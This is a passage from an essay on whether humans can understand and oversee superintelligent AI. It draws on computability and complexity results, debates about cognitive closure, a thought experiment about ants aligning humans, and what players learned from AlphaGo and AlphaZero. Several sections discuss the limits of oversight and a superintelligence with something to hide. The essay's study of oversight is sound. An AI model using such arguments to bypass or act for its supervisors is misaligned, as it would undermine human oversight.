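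He also argues from the pigeonhole principle that no human could fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has only finitely many states and those minds have far more. Nobody could indeed have a separate mental state for each state of a much larger mind, but the number of states is an obstacle to understanding only where no rule covers them. A long enough row of light switches also has more states than a human mind, and everyone understands it because one rule covers all the switches.

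Yampolskiy supports his argument with Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem, which Charlesworth takes to imply that no agent, human or artificial, can comprehend itself in a certain rigorous and deductive sense. Yampolskiy infers that such an agent couldn't explain itself. But somebody else might explain it, and a system can give the reason for one decision without comprehending everything about itself.

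### Questions that no program can always answer

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns questions about what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. No method can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever trip a city's circuit breakers. Given any program T, a programmer can write another that runs T to the end and then trips the breakers. If T is itself harmless, the new program trips the breakers exactly when T finishes. A checker that judged every program correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

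In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply computability theory to containing a superintelligence. They assume that it will have a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice.

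This rules out a checker that is right about every program. A checker could still approve a program when it finds a proof of safety and reject everything else. It would reject some harmless programs, but engineers could run only those that pass. Undecidability also limits a superintelligence, which can't solve Turing's halting problem either as long as it is a computer.

These theorems also depend on something being infinite. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves that no program can determine, for every system and every unit in it, whether the unit ever activates. The proof assumes that a unit can hold any of infinitely many values. But a number stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, and a network that makes a single pass from input to output always finishes. One could in principle settle any question about such a network's behaviour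 by trying every input. For the mortgage network this would take 10³⁰ runs, so the obstacle is the amount of computation. An agent that runs indefinitely and keeps adding to its notes is closer to the general case in the theorems, unless someone gives it a time limit.

### How hard is it to explain a network?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how much computation it takes to answer four questions about a single yes-or-no decision by a model. A question counts as easy if the work of answering it grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the hard questions, nearly all theorists believe that no method is always fast, although nobody has proved it.

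| Question about the decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Does this particular set of facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
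| How many of the inputs that share these facts would get a yes? | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

Any rejected applicant would ask the first question. The additive mortgage model refused the loan at −0.88 because 98 small facts, at −0.06 each, outweighed income and savings. If reversing a fact removes its contribution, one can rank the facts by how much each reversal would help and work down the list. Fifteen reversals bring the total to +0.02, and fourteen aren't enough.

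In a neural network the facts interact. A late payment might count only against the self-employed, so no fixed ranking of the facts works and one may have to try combinations. There are about 250 quadrillion ways to choose fifteen facts out of a hundred, and checking them at a billion a second would take eight years. But there are only 166,750 ways to change three facts or fewer, and a computer can try them in moments. An applicant can probably also do more with an answer that involves so few facts.

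Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability. One reason for caution is that, as the table shows, the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is hard to compute even for a decision tree, the textbook example of a readable model.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks try to find which small part of a network, called a circuit, produces a given behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They found that many are intractable, even to approximate, while some more modest versions are tractable.

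These are all worst-case results. They show that some networks are hard to explain, but a given network may not be one of them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes the same point about training. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that deciding whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can correctly classify a given set of examples is NP-complete. Yet engineers now train networks with many billions of weights. Their data are seldom the worst case, and they accept a good fit when a perfect one is out of reach. Interpretation might also work in practice despite the worst-case results, although it has had much less success so far.

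In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defends studying the worst case, as cryptographers do, because it shows what a full solution would require. This is reasonable when an opponent chooses the problem, and a superintelligence with something to hide might choose a very hard one. Developers who want to oversee a system can choose easier problems, and they can require the system to supply evidence with its answers. If a bank's system names fifteen changes to an application that together would have won approval, anyone can check the claim by running the network once on the changed application. It is much harder to check that no set of fourteen changes would have been enough.

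Developers can also restrict the design. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input and adds up the results, so it is close to the easy linear case. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) is about explaining such models with proofs, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is work toward provable guarantees for circuits. Nobody knows how capable a system built under such restrictions could become.

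### A limit from physics?

Li tries to derive a limit on understanding from thermodynamics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. An agent with limited power can therefore erase only so many bits a second. Li turns this limit into a "semantic constant". An agent can take in a change in the world as one meaningful step only if the shortest description of the change fits within the constant. Any other change lies past the agent's "intelligence horizon". On this account, a person could check that a superintelligence's plan had succeeded but could never know why.

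The numbers don't support this. A brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Li's formula, a person should be able to absorb the whole model about 400 million times a second. People actually read at about 130 bits a second, so something other than heat must limit human understanding.

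The formula also equates the length of a description with the number of bits an agent erases in thinking about it. These are different quantities, and Li postulates the link between them. Even with that link, the conclusion that people couldn't follow the superintelligence's strategy depends on the assumption that the strategy is algorithmically irreducible, with no chain of humanly manageable steps leading to it. Whether real strategies are like that is the question in dispute.

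### The proof that is missing

*Impossibility theorems in AI*, an online list of such results, quotes Lipton on proofs that no method of kind X can solve a problem. Lipton advises looking hard at methods outside X, because such proofs are often "not very careful about X". Here X is an explanation that loses nothing, or a checker that is right about every program, and neither is possible for all systems.

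To prove that oversight by comprehension must fail, someone would have to show that some decisions worth making have no explanation that answers the supervisors' what-if questions, uses concepts people could learn, and is short enough to follow. No one has proved that such decisions exist. They would also be hard to recognise, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every object. Failing to find a short explanation, even after a long search, doesn't show that none exists.

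Yampolskiy considers restricting a system to decisions that it knows it can explain. He advises against this because the system would sometimes pass over the best decision, which could itself be unsafe. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's simulated power grid, the readable tree outperformed the network. For a superintelligence, the explainable decisions might be far worse than the best ones, but neither the counting argument nor any theorem has yet shown how much worse.

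## Is the human mind closed to some ideas, or can it grasp anything explicable?

We can't tell from logic alone whether people could always learn the concepts that would make a machine's reasoning short enough to follow, because that depends on what human minds are like. Philosophers were debating the limits of human understanding long before the question of overseeing superintelligence arose. Some hold that certain truths are permanently beyond us, which they call cognitive closure. Others think people can come to understand anything that has an explanation.

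### What the dog can't learn

The linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into problems, which humans can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they never can. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn built an argument on this idea. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory.

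He argues that evolution produced minds as it produced bodies, and that each kind has its own strengths and blind spots. Armadillos can't do arithmetic, and monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, though electrons exist all the same. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who rejects the argument, illustrates it with a dog that will never understand prime numbers. Human brains evolved too, so unless reality somehow depends on what we can think, nothing guarantees that every true theory is within our reach.

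Erhan Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts that this argument shows closure is possible, but points out that it doesn't show whether anything is actually closed to us, or what.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that the comparison with animals fails, because a dog that can't understand prime numbers isn't puzzled by them either, whereas people can state the questions that baffle them. Dennett adds that human language lets us understand endlessly many new sentences, presumably including those that would state the answers. Kriegel argues that it makes no sense to say we understand a problem but could never understand what would count as its solution.

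McGinn had already described the kind of mind Kriegel rules out. All its ideas are copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume thought ours were. Such a mind could wonder why some things are solid and others liquid, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so the physical world would puzzle it forever. Dennett's point about sentences also proves less than it seems to, because an endless supply of sentences may still leave out some concepts. Using only the ten digits, for example, one can write infinitely many whole numbers but never a half.

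In his own defence of the analogy, *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, Demircioğlu distinguishes linguistic from non-linguistic closure. He argues that the objection doesn't affect an analogy based on non-linguistic closure in animals. McGinn's example of someone blind from birth suggests why language might not be enough. She can follow the grammar of any sentence about red and use the word correctly, yet she lacks the concept of what it is like to see red. In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioğlu also rejects Kriegel's direct argument against McGinn. The analogy with animals therefore probably survives as a reason to take closure seriously, but it doesn't show how common closure is.

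### McGinn's one worked example

McGinn thinks humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people can look for that property only through introspection and observation. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Observation shows them the brain as an object in space, made of smaller parts, and he thinks no arrangement of such parts would let them understand why somebody feels pain. Theorising about things nobody can see doesn't help, in his view, because people build such theories by extending what they do see. For example, they arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining very small versions of ordinary objects.

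The weak point in McGinn's argument is his claim that no spatial property of the brain could explain consciousness. He asks readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. But that tests only what readers in 1989 could imagine. John Locke concluded on similar grounds that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn himself says that Locke now looks wrong. Demircioğlu objects that if the missing property isn't spatial, it is hard to see how the explanation could be a natural one, as McGinn insists it is. People call Descartes's theory of the soul non-natural because the soul it describes isn't spatial.

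McGinn says, though, that greater general intelligence wouldn't help with problems that are closed to us. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. If he is right, a machine might outperform people at everything else and still share this blind spot. To grasp ideas that we can't, it would need a different way of forming concepts, and McGinn speculates about a mind that thinks of brains and experiences in the way we think of numbers. He calls a problem relatively closed if some other kind of mind could solve it, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could, in which case the machine couldn't solve it any more than its supervisors could.

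### Having the theory without the feel for it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn conflates two senses of "understand". They distinguish representational closure, where people can never produce the true theory of something, from psychological closure, where people have the true theory but can't grasp it intuitively.

They illustrate the difference with quantum mechanics, which describes particles as being in a superposition of two locations at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can represent it with Schrödinger's equation and predict very accurately how particles behave. Mathematicians likewise work with infinity without being able to imagine an infinite space. The opposite failure is also common. Astronomers had a good grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the earth, but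 the system was false.

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn shows at most that a theory of consciousness would never feel right to us. This is a little unfair, since he also argues that people couldn't even form the concept the theory needs. But that argument depends on asking readers to imagine a satisfying answer, so their criticism applies to its main support. They say in a footnote that they have refuted McGinn's argument but haven't shown that the mind is open to everything.

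The comprehension a supervisor needs is closer to the representational kind. Suppose a physicist sends electrons through two narrow slits towards a screen, where they build up a pattern of stripes. She can say what will happen to the stripes if someone blocks one slit or moves the slits further apart, so she passes the what-if test even if she has never been able to picture what an electron does on the way. People might likewise be able to reason about a machine's strategy that they find thoroughly unintuitive. But having a correct theory isn't enough. If a superintelligence printed one out and people could only copy it, or feed numbers into it without knowing when it applied, they would fail the test. Vlerick and Boudry also require more than having a theory; the ideas must form a connected network that fits the facts.

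Boudry and Vlerick (2018), in *The end of inquiry?*, argue that people can extend both their theories and their intuitions. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can on paper, because the notation breaks the task into manageable steps and the paper stores the result of each step. Scientists also divide up work that is too much for any one brain.

Metaphor helps more with intuition. Beginners often learn about electric current by thinking of water in pipes. The comparison eventually fails, since current doesn't pour out of a cut wire the way water pours out of a cut pipe, but by then the learner knows enough to do without it. Intuitions have also shifted on a larger scale. Vlerick and Boudry quote Robert McCauley's remark that the ideas of a moving earth and deadly microbes once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now.

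Since people can keep combining such aids in new ways, Boudry and Vlerick see no good reason to suspect that human comprehension has an outer limit. That seems a fair reading of the history of science, but it has the same problem as Dennett's sentences, because an open-ended process can go on forever and still miss things. Boudry and Vlerick also ask what it would be like if inquiry halted. It might stop suddenly, as if at a brick wall, or slow down gradually, as if in a swamp. The swamp leaves more hope because people can always struggle on a bit further, but that is much less comforting to a supervisor with a deadline.

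### Are people universal explainers?

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, goes further than Boudry and Vlerick. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that this can't be so. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the passage, and together with a later interview it gives an argument in five steps.

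1. A brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Another mind's hardware can therefore be better than a brain only in speed and memory.
3. People can add to both. They have done so for centuries with pencil and paper, and now they do it with computers.
4. If something remained beyond people even then, it would be inexplicable, and to believe in such things is to believe in the supernatural.
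5. So people can understand whatever can be explained.

Deutsch uses the term "universal explainer" for anyone who can understand whatever can be explained. He guesses that any true AI would be one too, which would make it a person able to understand the same things as other people.

The first step, that the human mind is computationally universal, is widely accepted if one ignores the limits on memory. But Wolfram notes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that even quite simple systems are universal, so he doesn't think we can learn from computation in general what new things a larger brain might do.

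The fourth step needs more support, because a person can run a program without understanding it, as anyone working through Deep Blue's computations on paper would. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten he could have learned to shuffle the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why, but couldn't have worked out the rules again if he forgot them.

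In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that an ape could probably be given a fully human intellect by changing its brain in intricate detail, neuron by neuron. He counts this as installing a program, since the ape's brain already has enough capacity, yet apes explain nothing. If he is right about them, the program separates people from apes, and facts about universal hardware don't settle which explanations the human program can reach.

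To get from a claim about computing to one about explaining, Deutsch has to assume that a mind able to create explanations at all can in time create any explanation. He assumes this "tentatively", because the abilities that set humans apart seem to have arrived in one jump and he knows of no plausible argument that they come at separate levels. His charge of supernaturalism fails without this assumption, because monkeys can't understand electrons, yet electrons aren't supernatural. If the assumption holds, the example is irrelevant, since monkeys don't create explanations.

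Deutsch's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Anyone can claim that the answer to a hard question is beyond us, but he says the claim needs an explanation of why the answer is out of reach, like mathematicians' proofs that certain statements are undecidable. McGinn at least tries to provide such an explanation for consciousness, though nobody has provided one for the plans of a superintelligence.

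Patel asks what could disprove Deutsch's view that every interesting problem can be solved. Deutsch answers that no experiment could, because his view is a philosophical theory. McGinn, on the other side, similarly admits that a long history of failure is suggestive but hardly conclusive, since someone might always be about to find the solution. So if people failed for a century to understand some machine's reasoning, both sides could keep their views.

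### Explaining anything, eventually

Patel tests the theory by asking whether the least literate adults could explain quantum computing. He cites a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

Deutsch says anyone without serious brain damage can grasp anything explicable. He thinks a difficulty that so many people share can't be caused by the brain's hardware. They would have to want to learn, though, and might first have to absorb much of a culture they didn't grow up in. He mentions relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel finds it odd that people would choose the lower pay and worse test scores that go with not learning. In a separate essay, he objects that Deutsch's theory can't explain why some animals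 are smart and some humans aren't.

Deutsch can defend his position against these examples, but only by making it less useful. Even if anyone can understand anything given the right background, motivation and perhaps ten years of study, a grid engineer can't tell from this whether she can understand tonight's proposal. Deutsch himself accepts practical limits of this kind. He says some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

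There are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips through thirty cities, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe to try them all. In practice, computers solve problems of this size quickly because mathematicians found methods that don't try every route. It makes no difference to someone waiting for the answer whether the machine was faster or used a better method.

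For this reason a large enough difference in speed and memory can amount to a difference in kind. Suppose a system reasons ten thousand times as fast as the engineer. Going through five minutes of its reasoning at her own pace would take her almost five weeks without sleep. She may not have to go through it all, since a justification is often much shorter than the search that led to it. But when there is no short justification, and the line will overload in five minutes, the system's reasons are as useless to her as if no human could understand them. The online essay *Are Human Brains Universal* argues that human civilisation could solve all the same problems as a superintelligence, only less efficiently. Even if that is true, the engineer has only five minutes to act.

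Deutsch proposes using the machine's own technology to speed up human thought. Patel doubts that people can expand their speed and memory so easily, and he seems right about anything available now. A faster computer finishes an engineer's calculations sooner but doesn't make her think faster. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* allows that if new hardware slowly became part of his mind, his future self might come to understand anything, though that future self still couldn't come back and explain it to him as he is now.

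McGinn and Deutsch disagree about what people could grasp with unlimited time and help, and so do McGinn and his critics Vlerick and Boudry. Patel's question about literacy starts as a challenge to Deutsch's claim about what is possible in principle, but it is mostly relevant to how long understanding takes. There is much less disagreement about that. Deutsch puts speed and memory in a separate category and treats them as fixable, and none of the others suggests that an unaided person could keep up with a vastly faster reasoner. For oversight in the next few decades, the limit that matters is probably that people can't understand superintelligent systems quickly enough. One can accept this without deciding whether they could understand them given unlimited time.

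### What would ants ask for?

Whatever the grid engineer makes of the reasons for an action, she has always understood the action itself, such as moving two connections to another busbar. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks that people would not understand even the actions available to a superintelligence. It would probably have options that no human had thought of and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. People would then have trouble telling it what to do, even if it would follow their instructions.

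Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, or of a concept beyond human grasp. Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans, meaning that humans do what the ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. He writes seven short memoirs from the humans' point of view, each under a different arrangement, and in all of them something goes wrong or is lost.

In the first scenario, the humans only do tasks that ants have concepts for, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do because they have never studied anything like it. In the second, the humans can act as they like, but they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. So they cover the land with anteater farms, release the anteaters next to the ants, and spear them, usually before they do any harm. The ants would be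 horrified if they understood this, but nobody can explain a farm to an ant.

Later arrangements are more careful. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain what an infection is. Humans limited to actions that ants would recognise can steer a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal. In another version, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect one species on one planet. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided on spaceships that carry ants at close to the speed of light. Conitzer isn't sure the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand such things would have to be a different sort of creature.

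The trade-off seems real, because restricting a helper to what its masters understand wastes much of its ability, and removing the restriction leaves them unable to tell help from harm. How badly this would affect people depends on whether we would be like the ants, which the story assumes. Conitzer considers the opposing view, that nothing significant lies beyond what humans can learn, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. As evidence for a limit, he mentions quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century. But Vlerick and Boudry use the same example, and it supports their view better, since people invented quantum physics and build things with it, and ants have done nothing comparable. Conitzer also assumes that nobody enhances human brains, whereas Deutsch would allow enhancement, so they partly disagree about what help should count.

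Instructions can fail even when there is no gap in understanding like the one between ants and people. A doctor told to keep a patient alive once knew what that meant. By the 1960s, a ventilator could keep the heart beating in a body whose brain had permanently stopped working, and the instruction no longer told the doctor what to do. No human mind was closed to this possibility, and most people could understand it once a doctor explained it. Even so, after a Harvard committee proposed brain death as a criterion for death in 1968, it took another ten years for American states to have a uniform law on it to adopt. A superintelligence might come up with a hundred such options in a week, and it would then have to either wait for people to decide what they had meant or decide for them.

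## What did people learn from machines that beat them at chess and Go?

Chess players have faced stronger machines since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and Go players since 2016. They can study the machines' moves for as long as they like, so their experience is some of the best evidence on whether people can learn to understand decisions they couldn't have made themselves.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. One of the English-language commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee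 left the room, and when he came back he spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply.

*Move 37* explains that AlphaGo's move looked wrong because centuries of tournament play had taught players that the third and fourth lines are the efficient places to claim territory, and that a stone on the fifth gives the opponent too much ground beneath it. Fan Hui, a European champion who had already lost to AlphaGo, said he had never seen a human play such a move.

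DeepMind could estimate how surprising move 37 was because it had trained part of AlphaGo on human games to predict what a person would play. The company's statement after the match, which History of Information reproduces, put the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. That figure doesn't measure how good the move was. AlphaGo chose it after also searching through possible continuations and estimating who would win each one. It won that game and later the match, four games to one.

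Move 37 makes sense in ordinary Go terms. White gets secure territory along the edge, and in exchange Black gets strength towards the centre, where it supports Black's other stones. Traditional teaching had apparently misjudged the value of this trade. A decent amateur can follow the explanation, but using it is harder. Someone who has learned from the move should be able to say in which positions a fifth-line shoulder hit works and in which it gives away territory for nothing, and knowing that the move builds strength towards the centre isn't enough to do that.

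Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made another move that looked like a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says only that it "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo had lost the fourth game, so people couldn't safely trust all its odd-looking moves.

### Did professionals get better?

An exhibit on Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui's view that his 5–0 defeat began a new era for Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chances of winning after that move with the chances after the program's choice. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move.

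Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Players also more often tried moves that nobody had played before, and those new moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs may have freed players from tradition. Their caution is warranted because the study compares periods, and other things about professional Go changed too.

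It is also hard to tell from these results how much the players understood. The program used to score their moves is of the same general kind that professionals train with, so anyone who memorised the openings it rates highest would score better. Moves that are new in the record of human games aren't clear evidence of understanding either, because the players may have learned them from a program.

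### Teaching world champions

A better test would teach players a specific idea and then give them positions they hadn't seen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without human games.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of internal numbers, and its search compares possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took a continuation that the search chose and several that it rated lower. They looked for a weighted sum of as few of the internal numbers as possible that stayed higher along the chosen continuation than along the others, or lower for ideas about avoiding something. Each set of weights was a candidate concept. To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late,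 they started from positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

The researchers then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions and was tested on others. The researchers kept a concept only if this training helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

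A second filter tested whether the concepts were new. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's games and another from grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

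| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but this is weak evidence that the teaching worked. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed level on 3. If the teaching had done nothing and each change had been equally likely to go either way, 8 or more rises out of 10 would still happen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be stronger evidence, but that error looks too small. Because gains come in whole puzzles, eight rises and two falls with that average would give a standard error of at least about 0.3 by the usual calculation across 13 concepts. The researchers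 call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed.

The lack of a control group is probably a bigger problem. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, so the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that players at this level look for strange moves all the time.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero sent it further along the diagonal, waited for Black to chase it away with a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour seems pointless, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points for six by the usual count, and stands better. A club player can understand the reason for the detour by asking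 what would happen if the pawn had not moved, because the same sacrifice would then lose.

It is much less clear what this puzzle has in common with the others on the same concept. Schut and colleagues admit this and describe the concept only roughly, as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims. One grandmaster's score on that concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, and the grandmaster may have learned to apply an idea that nobody can yet describe precisely. A supervisor with this kind of skill might recognise a good decision but be unable to explain to a colleague why it was good.

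An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this only for a few concepts that had already passed a teachability test, and the method could detect only concepts of one simple mathematical form.

People may have a head start in understanding such networks. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports finding many human chess concepts in a program that had never seen a human game. But the overlap may shrink in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but this fell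 to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers. These figures don't measure whether people could learn whatever has replaced the familiar ideas.

### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame tablebase plays better than AlphaZero, but only when a few pieces are left. It lists every possible position with those pieces and the result of perfect play from each. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built one of the first, for king and queen against king and rook, and ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)* describes his method. The program lists all 1.9 million positions and marks every checkmate with a zero. Then it works backwards, marking a one on any position from which a player can move to a zero. It marks a two on any position where every legal move leads to a one, and continues this way until it can mark no more.

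The longest win in this ending takes 31 moves. Strong players, including the US champion Walter Browne and the world-class grandmaster Artur Yusupov, thought it was easy and then failed against the computer. Peter Leko, who later challenged for the world championship, also failed when he was 14. But he worked out a method in bed that night and beat the computer flawlessly at breakfast.

The longest six-piece wins are harder to understand. Frederic Friedel of ChessBase once showed two positions from the middle of a 200-move win to Kasparov and four leading analysts, who were helping him prepare for a world championship. White needed eight accurate moves to get from one position to the other, and any slip would have let Black draw. Friedel asked only which position came first. After a few minutes the whole team laughed and said it was impossible to tell.

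In 2022, Marc Bourzutschky published the longest forced win on record, which has eight pieces. White has a rook, two bishops and a pawn against a queen and a pawn, and needs 584 moves to give checkmate or reach a won seven-piece ending. According to his note in the forum thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?* (Halbersma, syzygy and others), two independent programs confirmed the result. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that in 2006 he and a colleague announced a 517-move win with seven pieces.

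Lichess' *Op1* announces about 500 trillion eight-piece positions that anyone can download or look up. Looking up a position can settle an old argument at once, such as whether Black had only one drawing move at a famous moment in the 1984 match between Karpov and Kasparov, which had taken analysts about thirty years to establish. The collection covers 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions, so a win longer than 584 moves may well exist.

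People can see which move a chess tablebase gives, know for certain that it wins, and explain in a paragraph how the tablebase works, but they don't understand why the move wins. ChessBase shows a six-piece position in which one quiet rook move leads to mate in 254, and the only justification anyone can give is that every other move lets Black draw.

There may be no better reason to find, because the value of such a position may depend on millions of others, with no pattern that sums them up, much as the billionth digit of pi is whatever the calculation makes it. In that case a greater mind wouldn't understand the move either, and would have to look it up. Ordinary chess engines, though far stronger than any person, seem to be in this situation. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* discusses a 1998 youth game in which Black had a forced win in 370 moves, and an engine without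 the table rates Black as only slightly better. But nobody has proved that these endings have no simpler explanation, and Leko's night in bed is a reason not to assume it too quickly.

### How much depends on the domain?

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, has suggested that whether people can follow a superintelligence depends on the domain. Spectators can follow AlphaZero's games because superhuman chess is still chess. City planning may be similar, because a good city has to make sense to its residents. He is less sure about medicine. A treatment that reverses ageing might depend on many biological interactions that don't fit any human concepts, and checking its long-term effects could take decades of trials.

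The chess record suggests that people's ability to understand what machines do varies even within a single domain. People can follow AlphaZero's bishop detour in five minutes, but nobody can explain Bourzutschky's 584-move win. The difference seems to depend partly on whether a move's purpose becomes clear within a few turns, and partly on whether the same idea comes up often enough for players to practise it.

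Manheim replies to the endgame example that tablebases work by exhaustive search, which isn't where greater intelligence helps most. Most real problems have far too many possibilities to search exhaustively, so a superintelligence would also need shortcuts. Shortcuts depend on regularities, which people can sometimes learn. This is a fair reason for hope, though a network might store a regularity as a faint tendency across thousands of features, which would be very hard to teach.

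Games also give people unusually good conditions for learning. The rules never change, so a player always knows what the machine can do, whereas Conitzer expects a superintelligence to have options that nobody had thought of. Results are quick and unambiguous. Lee's defeat showed within hours that move 37 hadn't ruined AlphaGo's game, while it might take a generation to learn whether an ageing treatment works. Players can also return to any position, move one pawn and run the program again, whereas nobody can rerun a financial crisis with a different interest rate.

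Even under these conditions, people haven't caught up. ChessBase puts AlphaZero's rating at around 3500, and no human has reached 2900. If the rating formula is taken at face value, the best human in history would score about three points in a hundred games against it. After their lessons, the four world champions still disagreed with AlphaZero on 27 of 51 puzzles. If they had been supervising AlphaZero and had vetoed every move they disagreed with, they would have blocked more than half of its choices in those positions, and most of the blocked moves were probably better than the ones they preferred.

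## What does a proof that was checked before it was understood show?

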